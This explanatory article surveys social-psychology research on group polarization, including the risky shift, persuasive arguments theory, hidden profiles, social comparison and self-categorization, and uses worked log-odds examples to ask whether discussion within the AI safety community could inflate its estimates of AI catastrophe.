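# Group polarization and estimates of AI catastrophe

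## What is group polarization, and how was it found?

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often estimate the probability that it will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. This estimate is informally called P(doom). What counts as "comparable" varies enough between speakers that a figure means little without its definition. Many of those who give such figures belong to the AI safety community, the researchers, forum writers, funders and organisers who work on preventing AI catastrophe. Many of them have ties to effective altruism (a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways of doing good) or to LessWrong (an online forum about reasoning and AI). Members of this community talk to one another a great deal, and it is reasonable to ask whether these conversations have raised their estimates.

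Group polarization is the finding in social psychology that after a group discusses a question, its members' average view is more extreme in the direction they already leaned. The effect occurs mainly in like-minded groups, whose members lean the same way before the discussion, though a clear majority on one side can be enough.

### Measuring the effect

A researcher asks every member for a position on a scale, lets the group talk, asks again, and subtracts the first average from the second. If the average has moved further toward the side where it started, the difference counts as positive; if it has moved back, as negative. Write m₀ for the mean before discussion, m₁ for the mean after it, and r for the reference point, the neutral position from which "more extreme" is measured. Then

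shift = (m₁ − m₀) × sign(m₀ − r)

where the sign is +1 for a group that started above the neutral point and −1 for a group that started below it.

In *Group-Induced Extremization*, a review of the ten studies then in print, Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude give an invented example of four people on a scale from −5 to +5. Before discussion, their positions are +5, +2, +1 and −2, which average 1.5. After discussion, the fourth member has moved to 0 and the others have not moved. The average has risen by 0.5 to 2.0, so the group has polarized. Yet the only member who changed became neutral, and the members' average distance from the midpoint fell from 2.5 to 2.0. A group can therefore polarize without any member becoming more extreme, and averages alone cannot show whether any member did.

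"Extreme" is relative here, so a group that moves from mild approval to slightly stronger approval has polarized. Whether a shift counts as polarization also depends on the neutral point, r. A scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement has an obvious middle, but the neutral probability of human extinction is much less obvious.

### From the risky shift to a general rule

Around 1960, people commonly believed that committees were more cautious than their individual members. In a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, Stoner (1961) compared the two. His participants were male graduate students of industrial management. Each read twelve short dilemmas in which someone must choose between a safe option and a riskier one with a better payoff. In one, a man with a secure job for life has an offer from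 a new company with an uncertain future. The student had to give the lowest probability of the company proving financially sound at which the man should accept, so an answer of 3 in 10 recommends more risk than 7 in 10. The students answered alone, then met in groups that had to agree unanimously on each dilemma, and finally recorded their private judgments again, knowing that these could differ from the group's decision.

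Twelve of the thirteen groups settled on riskier advice than their members had given alone, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999). Private judgments moved less uniformly, with 39% shifting toward risk, 16% toward caution, and 45% not changing. Wallach, Kogan and Bem used similar dilemmas in 1962 and still found riskier private judgments weeks after the discussion, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization*.

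Psychologists named this the risky shift and tried to explain why groups like risk. One popular idea was that a group spreads the responsibility for a bad outcome. But the premise that groups like risk turned out to be wrong. On some dilemmas they reliably moved toward caution, such as whether to marry and whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. In another, Roger, a father of two with a secure but badly paid job and no savings, hears a tip about a stock that may triple or collapse. Most people advise Roger to be careful, and they do so more strongly after a group discussion. Stoner studied shifts in both directions in his doctoral thesis, *The effect of general values on cautious and risky shifts* (1967).

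The pattern behind both was already visible in the 1961 data. The dilemmas with the largest risky shifts were the ones on which students had already leaned strongly toward risk, while those that started near the middle of the scale moved little or not at all. Shifts followed the direction of the initial lean and tended to be larger when the lean was stronger. The shift had looked like a liking for risk because students already favoured risk on the dilemmas that moved furthest. The cautious half of the pattern has weaker support in some experiments. When Fraser, Gouge and Billig ran dilemmas in 1971 on a seven-point scale, with low numbers being risky, the risk-leaning items moved from 2.42 to 1.67 and the caution-leaning items only from 5.27 to 5.45, and Lamm and colleagues list polarization for the risky items alone.

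If the effect depends on a group's initial lean, it should not be specific to risk. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni tested this in France in 1969 and gave group polarization its name. About 140 male secondary-school students stated their attitudes toward President de Gaulle and toward Americans. They then discussed these attitudes and agreed on a group position. In another experiment, the students judged how favourable various written statements were to de Gaulle. A year later, in the United States, David Myers and George Bishop sorted high-school students into more and less racially prejudiced groups. The groups discussed statements on race relations but did not have to reach agreement.

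| Experiment and topic | Scale | Before | After | Shift | Shift as share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscovici and Zavalloni, de Gaulle | −3 to +3 | 0.90 | 1.18 | +0.28 | 5% |
| Moscovici and Zavalloni, Americans | −3 to +3 | −0.61 | −1.09 | +0.48 | 8% |
| Moscovici and Zavalloni, statements rated favourable | 1 to 7 | 5.53 | 5.91 | +0.38 | 6% |
| Moscovici and Zavalloni, statements rated unfavourable | 1 to 7 | 2.25 | 1.88 | +0.37 | 6% |
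| Myers and Bishop, race relations, less prejudiced groups | −9 to +9 | 2.94 | 3.41 | +0.47 | 3% |

The means come from the review by Lamm and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from them. The French students began mildly in favour of de Gaulle and mildly against Americans, and both attitudes became slightly stronger, by a few per cent of the scale. The more prejudiced American groups moved further than the less prejudiced ones and in the opposite direction, ending at −3.01, so discussion widened the gap between them.

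When researchers pick people for unusually high or low scores, as Myers and Bishop did, those people's next scores tend to drift back toward the middle, because some of the first scores were flukes. That drift cannot explain groups that moved outward. Answering twice does not seem to be the cause either. Lamm and colleagues report that in studies with a control condition, people who retook the test without any discussion in between did not shift. In several of the experiments that required agreement, including Moscovici and Zavalloni's, the researchers also took a third measurement, this time of individuals, after the meeting and found that the effect had lasted.

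Most of this work concerns attitudes and advice, whereas P(doom) is an estimate of probability. The closest early study is Willem Doise's 1971 reanalysis of data in which people estimated the likelihood of an event or state of affairs on a scale from 0% to 100%. Discussion made those groups' positions more extreme too, though the review doesn't give the size of the effect. Sunstein adds that researchers have found polarization even on obscure matters of fact, such as how far below sea level Sodom lies.

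### The Colorado experiment

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, studied ordinary citizens rather than students, and used current political questions. They recruited sixty-three people in Colorado and put them into small discussion groups by city, so that people from Boulder, which is predominantly liberal, talked with each other, as did people from Colorado Springs, which is predominantly conservative. Every group discussed global warming, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples.

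The liberals became more liberal on all three questions, and the conservatives became more conservative. The working-paper version of Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie's *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* also reports that the division between Boulder and Colorado Springs grew significantly, while disagreement within the groups shrank. After the discussion, a group member would therefore have had less dissent to hear on questions that badly split the country as a whole.

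The two cities moved in opposite directions, which rules out anything that would push everybody the same way, such as a generally persuasive argument for civil unions. But the experiment had no mixed groups of Boulder and Colorado Springs residents, so it doesn't show whether people became more extreme because they talked with like-minded people or because argument of any kind hardens people in what they already think. The effective sample is also smaller than sixty-three, because members of a group influence each other. The independent observations are the groups, and there cannot have been many of those.

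### Choice shift, conformity, groupthink and divided camps

Stoner measured both what the groups decided and what their members privately thought afterwards, which later writers often conflate. The difference between a group's joint decision and the average of its members' earlier private decisions is called a choice shift, and it can occur without anybody changing their mind. Suppose five people privately estimate some risk at 10%, 10%, 10%, 30% and 90%. The average is 30%, but if they decide by majority, the group's answer is 10%, a large choice shift that comes entirely from the voting rule. Sunstein points out that a unanimity rule can shift the decision the other way, toward the extreme, if the members with the most extreme views are also the most stubborn. Simply Psychology, following the sociologist Noah Friedkin, uses "choice shift" more broadly, for any change in the average after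 interaction. P(doom) is a private estimate that nobody votes on, so the measurements of private opinion are the ones relevant to the AI safety community.

Conformity is harder to separate from polarization, because a group can become more extreme just by its dissenters giving way to the majority, as the one dissenter did in the four-person example above. Sunstein argues that polarization cannot be a matter of conformity, because people who conform would move to the average of the initial positions, and here the average moves. This rules out conformity to the average, but not conformity to the majority. Lamm and colleagues think that conformity to the majority produced much of the early evidence, because most of the experiments used questions on which opinion was already lopsided, so a typical group contained a majority and a few dissenters who could join it. They do not claim that this explains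 everything. One study found that individual positions also became more extreme, and groups whose members all start on the same side have no minority to convert. Still, a good part of what the literature counts as polarization may be dissenters joining the majority.

A group can also converge without polarizing. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues define homogenization as a fall in the variance of attitudes, and polarization as a movement of the mean toward the nearer extreme. If three people start at 2, 4 and 6 and all end at 4, they have homogenized completely but have not polarized. The Colorado groups both homogenized and polarized.

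Groupthink, a term from the psychologist Irving Janis, is bad decision-making in a close-knit group, where the members' wish for unanimity overrides their effort to appraise the alternatives realistically. Polarization requires neither close ties nor bad reasoning. Stoner's students and the Colorado citizens met as part of an experiment, and the shift in their averages does not by itself show whether they weighed the alternatives well. A group affected by groupthink may well polarize, but researchers cannot detect groupthink by measuring a shift.

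In newspapers, "polarization" usually means that two hostile camps have drifted apart, but psychologists use the word for a change within one group. Two opposing camps that each polarize will drift apart, as Boulder and Colorado Springs did. Camps can also separate because moderates leave or change sides, and a single group can polarize with no opponent. An average across groups can hide polarization within them. Lamm and colleagues describe a sample in which most groups lean one way and one group leans the other. If discussion moves every group further in the direction it already leans, that one group's shift pulls the sample's average back toward the middle. In the same way, a community made up of many small conversations could be full of polarized groups while its overall average hardly moved.

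### Sunstein's law

From results like these, Sunstein concluded that people who deliberate in a group usually finish further out on whichever side they favoured at the start. He called this a law in 1999, and in *Going to Extremes*, Sunstein (2009) shortened it to "Groups go to extremes." He expected it to hold for juries, courts, political parties, faculties and internet discussion groups. As evidence for juries, he cited an experiment on punishment ratings. Mock juries whose members individually favoured severe punishment chose ratings above the median of their members' own ratings, while juries inclined to leniency went below it.

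Sunstein's title calls group polarization a "law", a strong word for a statistical tendency, but in the text he writes more carefully of regularities. He mentions in a footnote that the groups in James Fishkin's deliberative polls, which work from prepared materials on each issue, do not systematically polarize. He attributes polarization to the limited stock of arguments available to a one-sided group and to the influence of members' opinions on each other.

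His paper makes two claims. The first is that like-minded people who discuss a question will in most cases end up with a more extreme average view on the side they already favored, whatever the question is. Discussion in a community already worried about AI should therefore raise its average P(doom). The second is that the causes of this shift give little reason for confidence that deliberation has improved anyone's view. The early experiments bear almost entirely on the first claim. Their questions were mostly about taste, politics or advice to a fictional stranger, and had no correct answers, so researchers could not check whether a group had moved closer to the truth.

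## How do one-sided arguments move a group?

Sunstein argued that one-sided groups polarize partly because their members have a limited stock of arguments to share. The idea comes from persuasive arguments theory, which the psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed in the 1970s. On their account, group members shift because they hear new arguments, most of which favour the side they already lean towards.

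The theory starts from the argument pool, meaning all the arguments on a question that a group's members could bring up. *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) describes how this pool can polarize the group. Each member knows only a sample of the pool and forms an initial attitude from it. If the pool holds more arguments for one side, most samples will too, and most members will start on that side. During the discussion, people tend to bring up arguments for the attitude they already have. Each member therefore learns some new arguments, mostly for their own side, and becomes more convinced, so the group would polarize even if everyone were honest and reasonable.

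How far an argument moves someone depends on how persuasive it is and how new it is to that person. The theory treats the effect as the product of the two, so an argument does nothing if it is bad or if the person has already taken it into account. Vinokur and Burnstein (1978), in *Novel argumentation and attitude change*, tested this with arguments about choice dilemmas like Stoner's. People found arguments that were both valid and novel more persuasive than arguments that were valid but obvious, or novel but weak. That ranking fits a simple sum of validity and novelty as well as a product. In their second study, which is stronger evidence, people read sets of valid arguments, some familiar and some new, and their attitudes moved in the direction of the new ones.

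### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), because the effects of independent pieces of evidence can be added on this scale. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds.

Suppose five people are estimating the risk of some catastrophe. Anyone who knew no arguments would put it at −3, or 4.7%. Each argument for a high risk moves a person up by 0.5, and each argument against moves them down by 0.5. A person's position is then

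log-odds = −3 + 0.5 × (arguments for − arguments against)

Each of the five knows three arguments for a high risk and one against, so each starts at −2, or 11.9%. They talk until everyone knows every argument that any of them knew. The first three rows of this table differ only in how much the members' initial arguments overlap. The last row adds two counterarguments from outside the group.

| Distinct arguments everyone ends up knowing | Log-odds after sharing | Probability |
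|---|---|---|
| 3 for, 1 against (all knew the same four) | −2 | 11.9% |
| 7 for, 2 against | −0.5 | 37.8% |
| 7 for, 5 against | −2 | 11.9% |
| 7 for, 7 against | −3 | 4.7% |

If all five members know the same four arguments, nobody hears anything new and no estimate changes. With seven arguments for and two against, each member hears four new arguments for a high risk and only one new argument against it. The difference of three, at 0.5 each, raises every member's estimate by 1.5. A group that already agrees therefore shifts only if its members reached the same side by different arguments and the new arguments they hear for that side outnumber the new ones against it.

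Five people with one counterargument each have at most five between them. That is the third row, where the new arguments cancel out exactly. To reach seven on each side, they would need two more counterarguments from somewhere else, such as a briefing or a new member. Their estimates would then fall back to 4.7%, and the discussion would have undone the effect of the one-sided samples they started with.

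The group whose estimate rises to 37.8% has polarized if the reference point is 4.7%, the estimate of someone who knows no arguments, but not if the reference point is 50%.

These numbers are invented, and the model assumes that the arguments are independent. Suppose three of the seven arguments for a high risk are the same argument in different words, each held by a different member. That leaves five distinct arguments for a high risk and two against, which give log-odds of −1.5, or a probability of 18.2%. A group that doesn't notice the overlap will still move to 37.8%.

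Arguments can also undermine one another, which simple addition leaves out. Proietti (2016), in *Understanding Group Polarization with Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, represents a debate as a network in which one argument may support or attack another. In his simplest case, two people oppose a proposal for different reasons, and after they talk, each has both reasons. A third person with an argument in favour brings the debate closer to a tie. But the first two may examine that argument more closely than the ones they like and find an objection to it, and the third person may do the same with their arguments. Their views can then diverge again even though they have all heard the same arguments, so hearing both sides doesn't always prevent polarization.

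### Arguments without positions, and positions without arguments

In an ordinary discussion, people hear arguments and learn where the others stand at the same time. To separate the two, researchers can share the arguments without the positions. In the usual procedure, as Proietti describes it, participants answer choice dilemmas and write down arguments on both sides. The researchers circulate these arguments, and participants rank them for persuasiveness and novelty before answering again. The shifts in their answers correlate strongly with how persuasive and how new the arguments were. Face-to-face debate does not make the shifts larger.

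In experiments Burnstein and Vinokur ran in 1973 and 1974, participants received new arguments without knowing the other members' attitudes. Brauer and colleagues count the results as support for the theory. People can evidently shift their views without knowing what the rest of the group thinks.

In 1975 Burnstein and Vinokur told participants what others had chosen without giving the reasons. Participants shifted their own choices if they could then think about the same dilemma and write down arguments on it, but not if they had to write about a different dilemma. Burnstein and Vinokur concluded that learning of another person's choice prompts people to think of possible reasons for it, and that these reasons persuade them. Two experiments with 122 students, reported in *What do difference between own, admired, and attributed choices have to do*, lend this some support. The students seemed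 to admire extreme choices because they took them as a sign that the person had good reasons.

This reading makes the theory more flexible but harder to refute. Proietti lists sharing arguments as a necessary condition for polarization, whereas Brauer and colleagues cite experiments in which people became more extreme just from seeing others' positions. Both can be right if people think of the missing arguments themselves, but then almost any shift could be attributed to arguments that nobody voiced. Burnstein and Vinokur maintained in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* (1977) that persuasive arguments alone are an adequate explanation. Their critics gave a larger role to social comparison, in which people learn where others stand and adjust their own position to be seen, or to see themselves, favourably.

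The claim that arguments matter at all is less controversial. In *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, Hinsz and Davis (1984) varied the number and persuasiveness of the arguments people exchanged, and both had significant effects. The results generally supported the theory but were hard to reconcile with a version in which people take a weighted average of the arguments. Six arguments of equal strength have the same average as two, so an average of the arguments alone cannot explain why the number mattered. The log-odds example avoids this problem because it adds the arguments together. Brauer and colleagues also cite a 1974 study by George Bishop and David Myers, in which the number of arguments and the side they favoured were good predictors of how far groups shifted.

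Most of these experiments used choice dilemmas, and evidence from real political discussion is rarer. In *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, Westwood (2015) recorded who said what to whom, and how good the arguments were, at a nationally representative deliberative event. Well-justified arguments exchanged directly between participants consistently predicted changes of opinion. Westwood did not assign the arguments at random, so the result is weaker evidence of cause than the laboratory work, but the setting was much more like ordinary debate.

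### Why groups repeat what everyone already knows

The worked example assumed that members tell each other everything, which real groups rarely do. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) begins with a similar case. Three people must choose between A and B, and seven items of information favor A while four favor B, all equally convincing. If each person knows five of the items for A and all four for B, each leans slightly toward A. Sharing everything should strengthen that preference, which is the usual pattern of polarization.

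If each person now knows only three of the items for A but still knows all four for B, everyone starts out preferring B, although the group as a whole has more reason to choose A. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Persuasive arguments theory implies that a thorough discussion should reverse the group's preference, because the only new information anyone can hear favours A. Burnstein and Vinokur had assumed that on the usual dilemmas the unshared arguments mostly favour the popular side, but the theory itself doesn't require this.

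Stasser and Titus asked 228 university students, in groups of four, to choose between three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each, and the remaining items were neutral. In some groups, every member read all the information. In the others, the experimenters created a hidden profile by giving each member only two of A's good points but all four of the bad ones. The four members together still had all the information, and the experimenters warned them that the others might know things they did not.

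Among the fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the partly informed groups. In one version, the experimenters slanted the information consistently toward B. Private support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterwards, although sharing all the information would have lowered it. In another version, they divided the members between B and C, expecting disagreement to draw out more of the hidden information, but these groups did no better. Seven partly informed groups chose A, and in each, at least two members had favoured A from the start.

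Stasser and Titus explain this with two biases. The first is that discussion favors information many members already know, partly because more people can bring it up. If each person who knows an argument has a 30% chance of mentioning it (an invented figure), an argument known to one member of a five-person group comes up 30% of the time, while one known to all five comes up 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83). The second bias is that people more readily recall and mention whatever supports their current preference, partly because others expect them to argue for it.

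These biases have opposite effects on a group that already leans one way. The shift is smaller when members leave out arguments that only they know, because much of the pool never reaches the others, and larger when they leave out counterarguments. If the five people in the worked example share all seven arguments for a high risk but keep their counterarguments to themselves, each ends with seven arguments for and one against. That gives log-odds of 0, or 50%, compared with 37.8% under full sharing.

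Stasser and Titus inferred what the groups had discussed from what members could remember before and after, but later studies examined the discussions themselves. *Information sharing in decision-making groups* (Larson, Foster-Fishman and Keys, 1994) found that groups of three choosing between candidates for a teaching job talked about much more of their shared than their unshared information. *Leadership style and the discussion of shared and unshared information* (Larson, Foster-Fishman and Franz, 1998) found that shared information also comes up earlier. Memory may help keep shared information in the discussion. In an experiment reported in *Recalling shared vs. unshared information mentioned during group discussion* (Larson and Harmon, 2007), people better remembered what they heard from others if they had already read it, so a new argument that someone mentions only once is easier to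 forget.

According to the textbook chapter *Shared Information Bias*, the bias is strongest on ambiguous questions of judgment, where a group aims for agreement because it has no clear way to identify a correct answer. It is also stronger when members want to reach a conclusion quickly, and weaker when they care most about making the best decision.

### When the new arguments run out

Persuasive arguments theory implies that polarization has a limit. Once everybody has taken an argument into account, hearing it again should have no effect because it is no longer new. In the worked example, the members' estimates can rise by at most 1.5 log-odds, however long they talk.

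They will approach this limit gradually. Suppose that any argument a member has not yet heard has a 30% chance of coming up in each conversation, on either side of the question. After t conversations, the average position is

log-odds = −2 + 1.5 × (1 − 0.7ᵗ)

which corresponds to 17.5% after one conversation, 26.6% after three and 36.8% after ten. Half of the movement comes from the first two. A lower chance of mentioning new arguments would slow the rise without changing where it ends, so a group that mostly repeats itself could go on shifting for quite a while. It could also seem to have settled while much of its pool remained unspoken.

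The theory can therefore explain a group's average rising for years only if the group keeps getting new arguments for the same side. These can come from newcomers, research, events in the world, or the members' own thinking. The theory does not explain a steady rise in a closed group whose members keep going over the same points.

Some evidence supports the idea that discussion changes opinions less on familiar questions. In *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, two experiments with 455 students put people from opposing sides together, and the gap between their attitudes shrank considerably. It shrank less on more popular topics, presumably because the students already knew more of the arguments. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups identify which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Discussing more unshared information affected the quality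 of their decisions, but discussing more shared information did not. But the study measured only whether groups chose correctly, and shared information might still make people more extreme without making them more accurate.

The fully informed groups in Stasser and Titus's experiment fit the limit less well. Every member had read the same information, yet private support for A rose from 67% to 85%. Some of this rise may have come from dissenters giving way to the majority. But the descriptions contained 48 items, and members may not have been able to keep them all in mind. After the discussion, they recalled fewer of the winning candidate's bad points than before. Stasser and Titus suggest that talking drew attention to the information favouring the popular candidate and away from the rest. A group might therefore keep shifting after it has run out of new arguments, if its members gradually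 forget the old ones on the other side.

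## How do comparison, identity and repetition move a group?

Social comparison, self-categorization and repeated expression could each keep a group shifting after its members have heard everything the others know, because none of them requires a new argument. Persuasive arguments theory cannot easily explain such a shift.

### Social comparison

People care how they compare with those around them. In a group that admires boldness, each member wants to be at least as bold as the others, but has to learn the others' positions to know how bold that is. A man who thought his advice was daring may find that everyone else's is just as daring. He now looks average, and he can change that by giving bolder advice. The psychologist Roger Brown, quoted by Brauer and colleagues, wrote in 1974 that being virtuous means differing from the mean "in the right direction and to the right degree". If every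 member adjusts like this, the group's average moves toward the side it already favoured.

Accounts differ on why people express more extreme views in groups. According to *Polarized Ukraine 2014*, a study that models political opinion using Twitter data, people work out the average view and then express a slightly more extreme one. According to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*, people already hold more extreme views but understate them for fear of seeming deviant, and they speak more freely once they find that others agree.

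An invented example shows how much this difference matters. Suppose five people each want to answer 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, but each assumes the others are at 40 and compromises halfway, at 60. When they learn that everybody answered 60, the same compromise takes them to 70, then to 75, and they approach 80 without hearing any arguments. If each person instead wants to be 5 points above the average, the average rises by 5 every time they compare answers, until they reach the end of the scale or going further no longer looks admirable.

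People who held back their views before a discussion and state them openly afterward have not changed their minds. A researcher who asked for their views both times would still record polarization. The same could happen with P(doom), which researchers can measure only by asking people.

Supporters of social comparison pointed out that a person's own choice on a dilemma tends to differ from the choice they expect of others and from the one they most admire. *What do difference between own, admired, and attributed choices have to do* suggests that people admire extreme choices partly for the reasons they imagine behind them. If so, these differences are weak evidence that people want to look good.

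A better test is to show people where others stand without giving them any arguments. Baron and Roper did this in 1976 and Myers in 1978. According to Brauer and colleagues, seeing the average answer or the spread of answers was enough to polarize people who had no discussion. Burnstein and Vinokur could reply that people who see others' choices think up reasons for them. Baron and Roper's experiment, however, used the autokinetic effect, an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room appears to move. The reply is less convincing there because it is hard to think of an argument that the light moved nine inches rather than six.

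Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron argued in 1977 that arguments and comparison both matter, "with persuasive arguments facilitating the shifts motivated by social comparison." On this view, people want to move for the sake of their standing, and a good argument makes the move easier to justify. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, Burnstein and Vinokur called this critique unconvincing and maintained that comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization. There is good evidence that comparison isn't necessary, since people shift after reading arguments without knowing anybody's position. The claim that it isn't sufficient is more doubtful. Burnstein and Vinokur ended by speculating about how their theory might extend to "argument-poor settings", and the autokinetic experiment looks like one of those.

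### Self-categorization

In self-categorization theory, people try to be good members of their group rather than to get ahead of it. A person comes to think of herself as belonging to a group, works out what its members typically think, and adopts that view. According to Simply Psychology, this typical view, or prototype, can be the group's average position, one of its most extreme, or something in between, depending on how members see their relations with other groups. Sunstein's objection to conformity as an explanation therefore does not apply to this theory, because the position people conform to may be more extreme than the average.

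The psychologist John Turner and his colleagues, who developed the theory, proposed a measure of how typical a position is, the meta-contrast ratio:

ratio = average distance from members of the other group ÷ average distance from other members of one's own group

A position scores highly if it is close to the rest of one's own group and far from the other group. Suppose the five members of a group are at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, with an average of 6. The table gives each member's ratio when everyone in the other group is at 2, when everyone in it is at 10, and when the comparison is with two equally large groups, one at 2 and one at 10.

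| Member's position | Other group at 2 | Other group at 10 | Groups at 2 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 2.40 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 1.71 | **2.86** | 2.29 |
| 6 | 2.67 | 2.67 | **2.67** |
| 7 | **2.86** | 1.71 | 2.29 |
| 8 | 2.40 | 0.80 | 1.60 |

When the group compares itself with people at 2, its most typical member is the one at 7, so if it conforms to its prototype, it will move up from its average of 6. When it compares itself with people at 10, its most typical member is the one at 5, so it will move down to the middle of the scale. If there are rival groups on both sides, it will stay at its average. A more distant rival does not necessarily move the group further. If the people at 2 move to 0, the members at 6 and 7 become equally typical, with a ratio of 4 each.

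Hogg, Turner and Davidson tested this in 1990 with groups facing riskier or more cautious comparison groups, and the direction of the shift depended on which kind a group faced. Neither persuasive arguments theory nor social comparison within a group explains this easily, because the members, their views and the arguments they know are the same whichever comparison group they face. Persuasive arguments theory could account for the result if a cautious comparison group reminds people of the arguments against caution, but that explanation again relies on arguments that nobody voiced.

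In experiments Diane Mackie published in 1986, people who thought of themselves as members of a group saw its typical position as more extreme, and moved further toward it, than people who did not. This supports the idea that group members conform to a norm they have exaggerated.

The theory is harder to test outside the laboratory. In an experiment, the researcher chooses the comparison group, but people in ordinary life belong to several groups and may compare each of them with several others. Almost any shift can therefore be made to fit the theory afterwards by choosing a suitable rival group. To test the theory properly, a researcher would have to ask people, before their discussion, which outsiders they have in mind.

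### Repeating a view and hearing it back

Brauer and colleagues noticed that the main explanations of polarization were about what people hear from others. But group members also talk, often making the same point several times. As they repeat a view, they focus on what supports it and gradually disregard what doesn't. Someone who keeps explaining why nuclear power plants should close will talk about accidents and waste many times and hardly mention the electricity the plants produce. In 1992, two of the three researchers, working with James Downing, had already found that the more often people stated their attitude to a political issue, the more extreme it became, even outside a group.

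In ordinary discussion, people who talk a lot about an issue usually hear a lot about it too. To separate the two, Brauer and colleagues put 140 students at the University of Colorado into 35 groups of four. The members of each group were on the same side of five national political issues and disagreed on a sixth, which was included to keep them interested. The students met in pairs fifteen times, for a minute each time. Each student talked for thirty seconds about the issue written on a slip of paper while the other listened. Students stated their view on an issue between zero and six times and heard about it between zero and five times, and the two counts were almost uncorrelated (0.06).

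Afterwards, the students rated all the issues on a 29-point scale, where the most extreme answers were 14 points from the middle. After adjusting for their initial ratings, they ended 5.81 points from the middle on the shared issues they had discussed and 4.84 points from it on the issues they had not discussed.

In a second study, groups of three had more natural conversations that lasted sixteen minutes. Two members of each group had secret instructions to keep bringing up particular issues, and the experimenter counted how often each person spoke. The analysis covered 44 groups, after excluding two that disagreed too much to count as like-minded. Their average distance from the middle rose from 8.36 to 8.85. The next table gives the estimated effect of each act of speaking or listening on a student's distance from the middle.

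| Change in extremity for | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| each time the student stated a view | +0.09 | +0.29 |
| each time the student heard a view | +0.05 (not significant) | −0.05 (not significant) |
| each additional person the student heard from | +0.21 (p = 0.051) | not estimated |

In the first study, students spoke about each shared issue 2.6 times on average. At 0.09 points each time, speaking accounts for about 0.23 points, roughly a quarter of the gap between discussed and undiscussed issues. Hearing views more often made no detectable difference, but hearing them from another person may have. The effect of speaking was larger in the second study, but students there had some choice about how much they spoke, so growing more enthusiastic during the conversation may have led some to speak more.

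People can also shift without speaking. *Ambiguity As A Mediator of Choice Shift Processes* (Hale, 1984) describes a 1967 experiment by Helmut Lamm in which participants who only listened to a discussion from another room or watched it through a two-way mirror still made risky shifts. But speaking seems to add to the effect. A 1976 review by Myers and Lamm, which Brauer and colleagues cite, reported that new arguments produce a smaller shift when people receive them without taking part in a discussion.

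How others respond may matter more than the repetition itself. Brauer and colleagues transcribed recordings from sixteen of the first study's groups and counted how often members used one another's arguments. The more they did so, the more strongly speaking polarized them (a correlation of 0.62, or 0.54 after controlling for the quality of the arguments). How often speakers repeated their own arguments was only weakly related to this effect.

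In the second study, the researchers told the third member of each group either to reuse the others' arguments or to avoid them. Each statement then added 0.44 points when the third member reused arguments and 0.14 when they avoided them. This difference was significant at the usual level only when the researchers left out one group, whose members had almost nothing to say about any of the issues. Groups told to reuse arguments also did not become reliably more extreme overall. So the study offers some support for the idea that hearing one's arguments repeated strengthens the effect of speaking, but not for the simpler claim that groups polarize more when their members echo each other.

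Brauer and colleagues think that when another person uses a speaker's argument, the speaker feels validated and concludes that the argument must have been good. Quillette's *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019) lists a similar idea, corroboration, as one of three causes of polarization, along with information and social comparison. People who are unsure of a view often state it moderately. When they find that others agree, they become more confident and state it more strongly. Robert Baron and colleagues tested this in 1996 and found that people could become more confident and more extreme when they learned that others shared their opinion.

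Hale provides some evidence for the first step. When people answered choice dilemmas without learning what others had chosen, they gave more moderate answers if the dilemma was ambiguous. Unlike social comparison, corroboration does not require any answer to be more admirable than another, so it could also apply to questions of fact. But the direction it moves a group depends on where unsure people start. If people answer 50% when they have no idea, a group whose members all think a risk is about 10% should lower their estimates as they become more confident.

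### Which mechanism matters most?

In 1986 Daniel Isenberg published a meta-analysis of experiments on arguments and comparison, statistically combining their results. He concluded that the two together produce polarization, but that arguments tend to have the larger effect. This is the best general answer available for the laboratory, though it depends on how strongly the experiments applied each cause. Giving people six good arguments, for example, may be a stronger intervention than giving them a glimpse of someone's answer. Isenberg also wrote before the main experiments on self-categorization and repetition, so his analysis doesn't cover those mechanisms.

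Vinokur and Burnstein tried to set up a test in which the argument and comparison theories predict opposite results. In most experiments, a majority leans one way from the start, and both theories predict a more extreme average. For *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, they formed groups from two similar-sized camps on opposite sides of a question. The camps should move apart if people want to stand out in the direction their own side values, but move closer if people respond to arguments they have not heard before, since each camp will hear the most new arguments from the other.

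The camps drew together, and the groups also polarized in the usual sense, but this shift was much smaller. Both can happen in the same discussion. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, three people start at 9 and finish at 7.5, while three others start at 3 and finish at 5. The group's average rises from 6 to 6.25, slightly further from the midpoint of 5, while the gap between the camps shrinks from 6 to 2.5.

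This result is strong evidence against the idea that people simply compete for standing within their own camp, but weaker evidence against comparison in general. Six people around a table may compare themselves with everybody present, which would give those at either end a reason to move inward. Self-categorization theory could also fit the result if the students thought of themselves as one discussion group rather than two camps. Because the researchers chose people for their opposed views, some of the convergence could be regression to the mean, the usual drift of high and low scores back toward the middle. That drift would not by itself explain why the camps converged less on popular topics.

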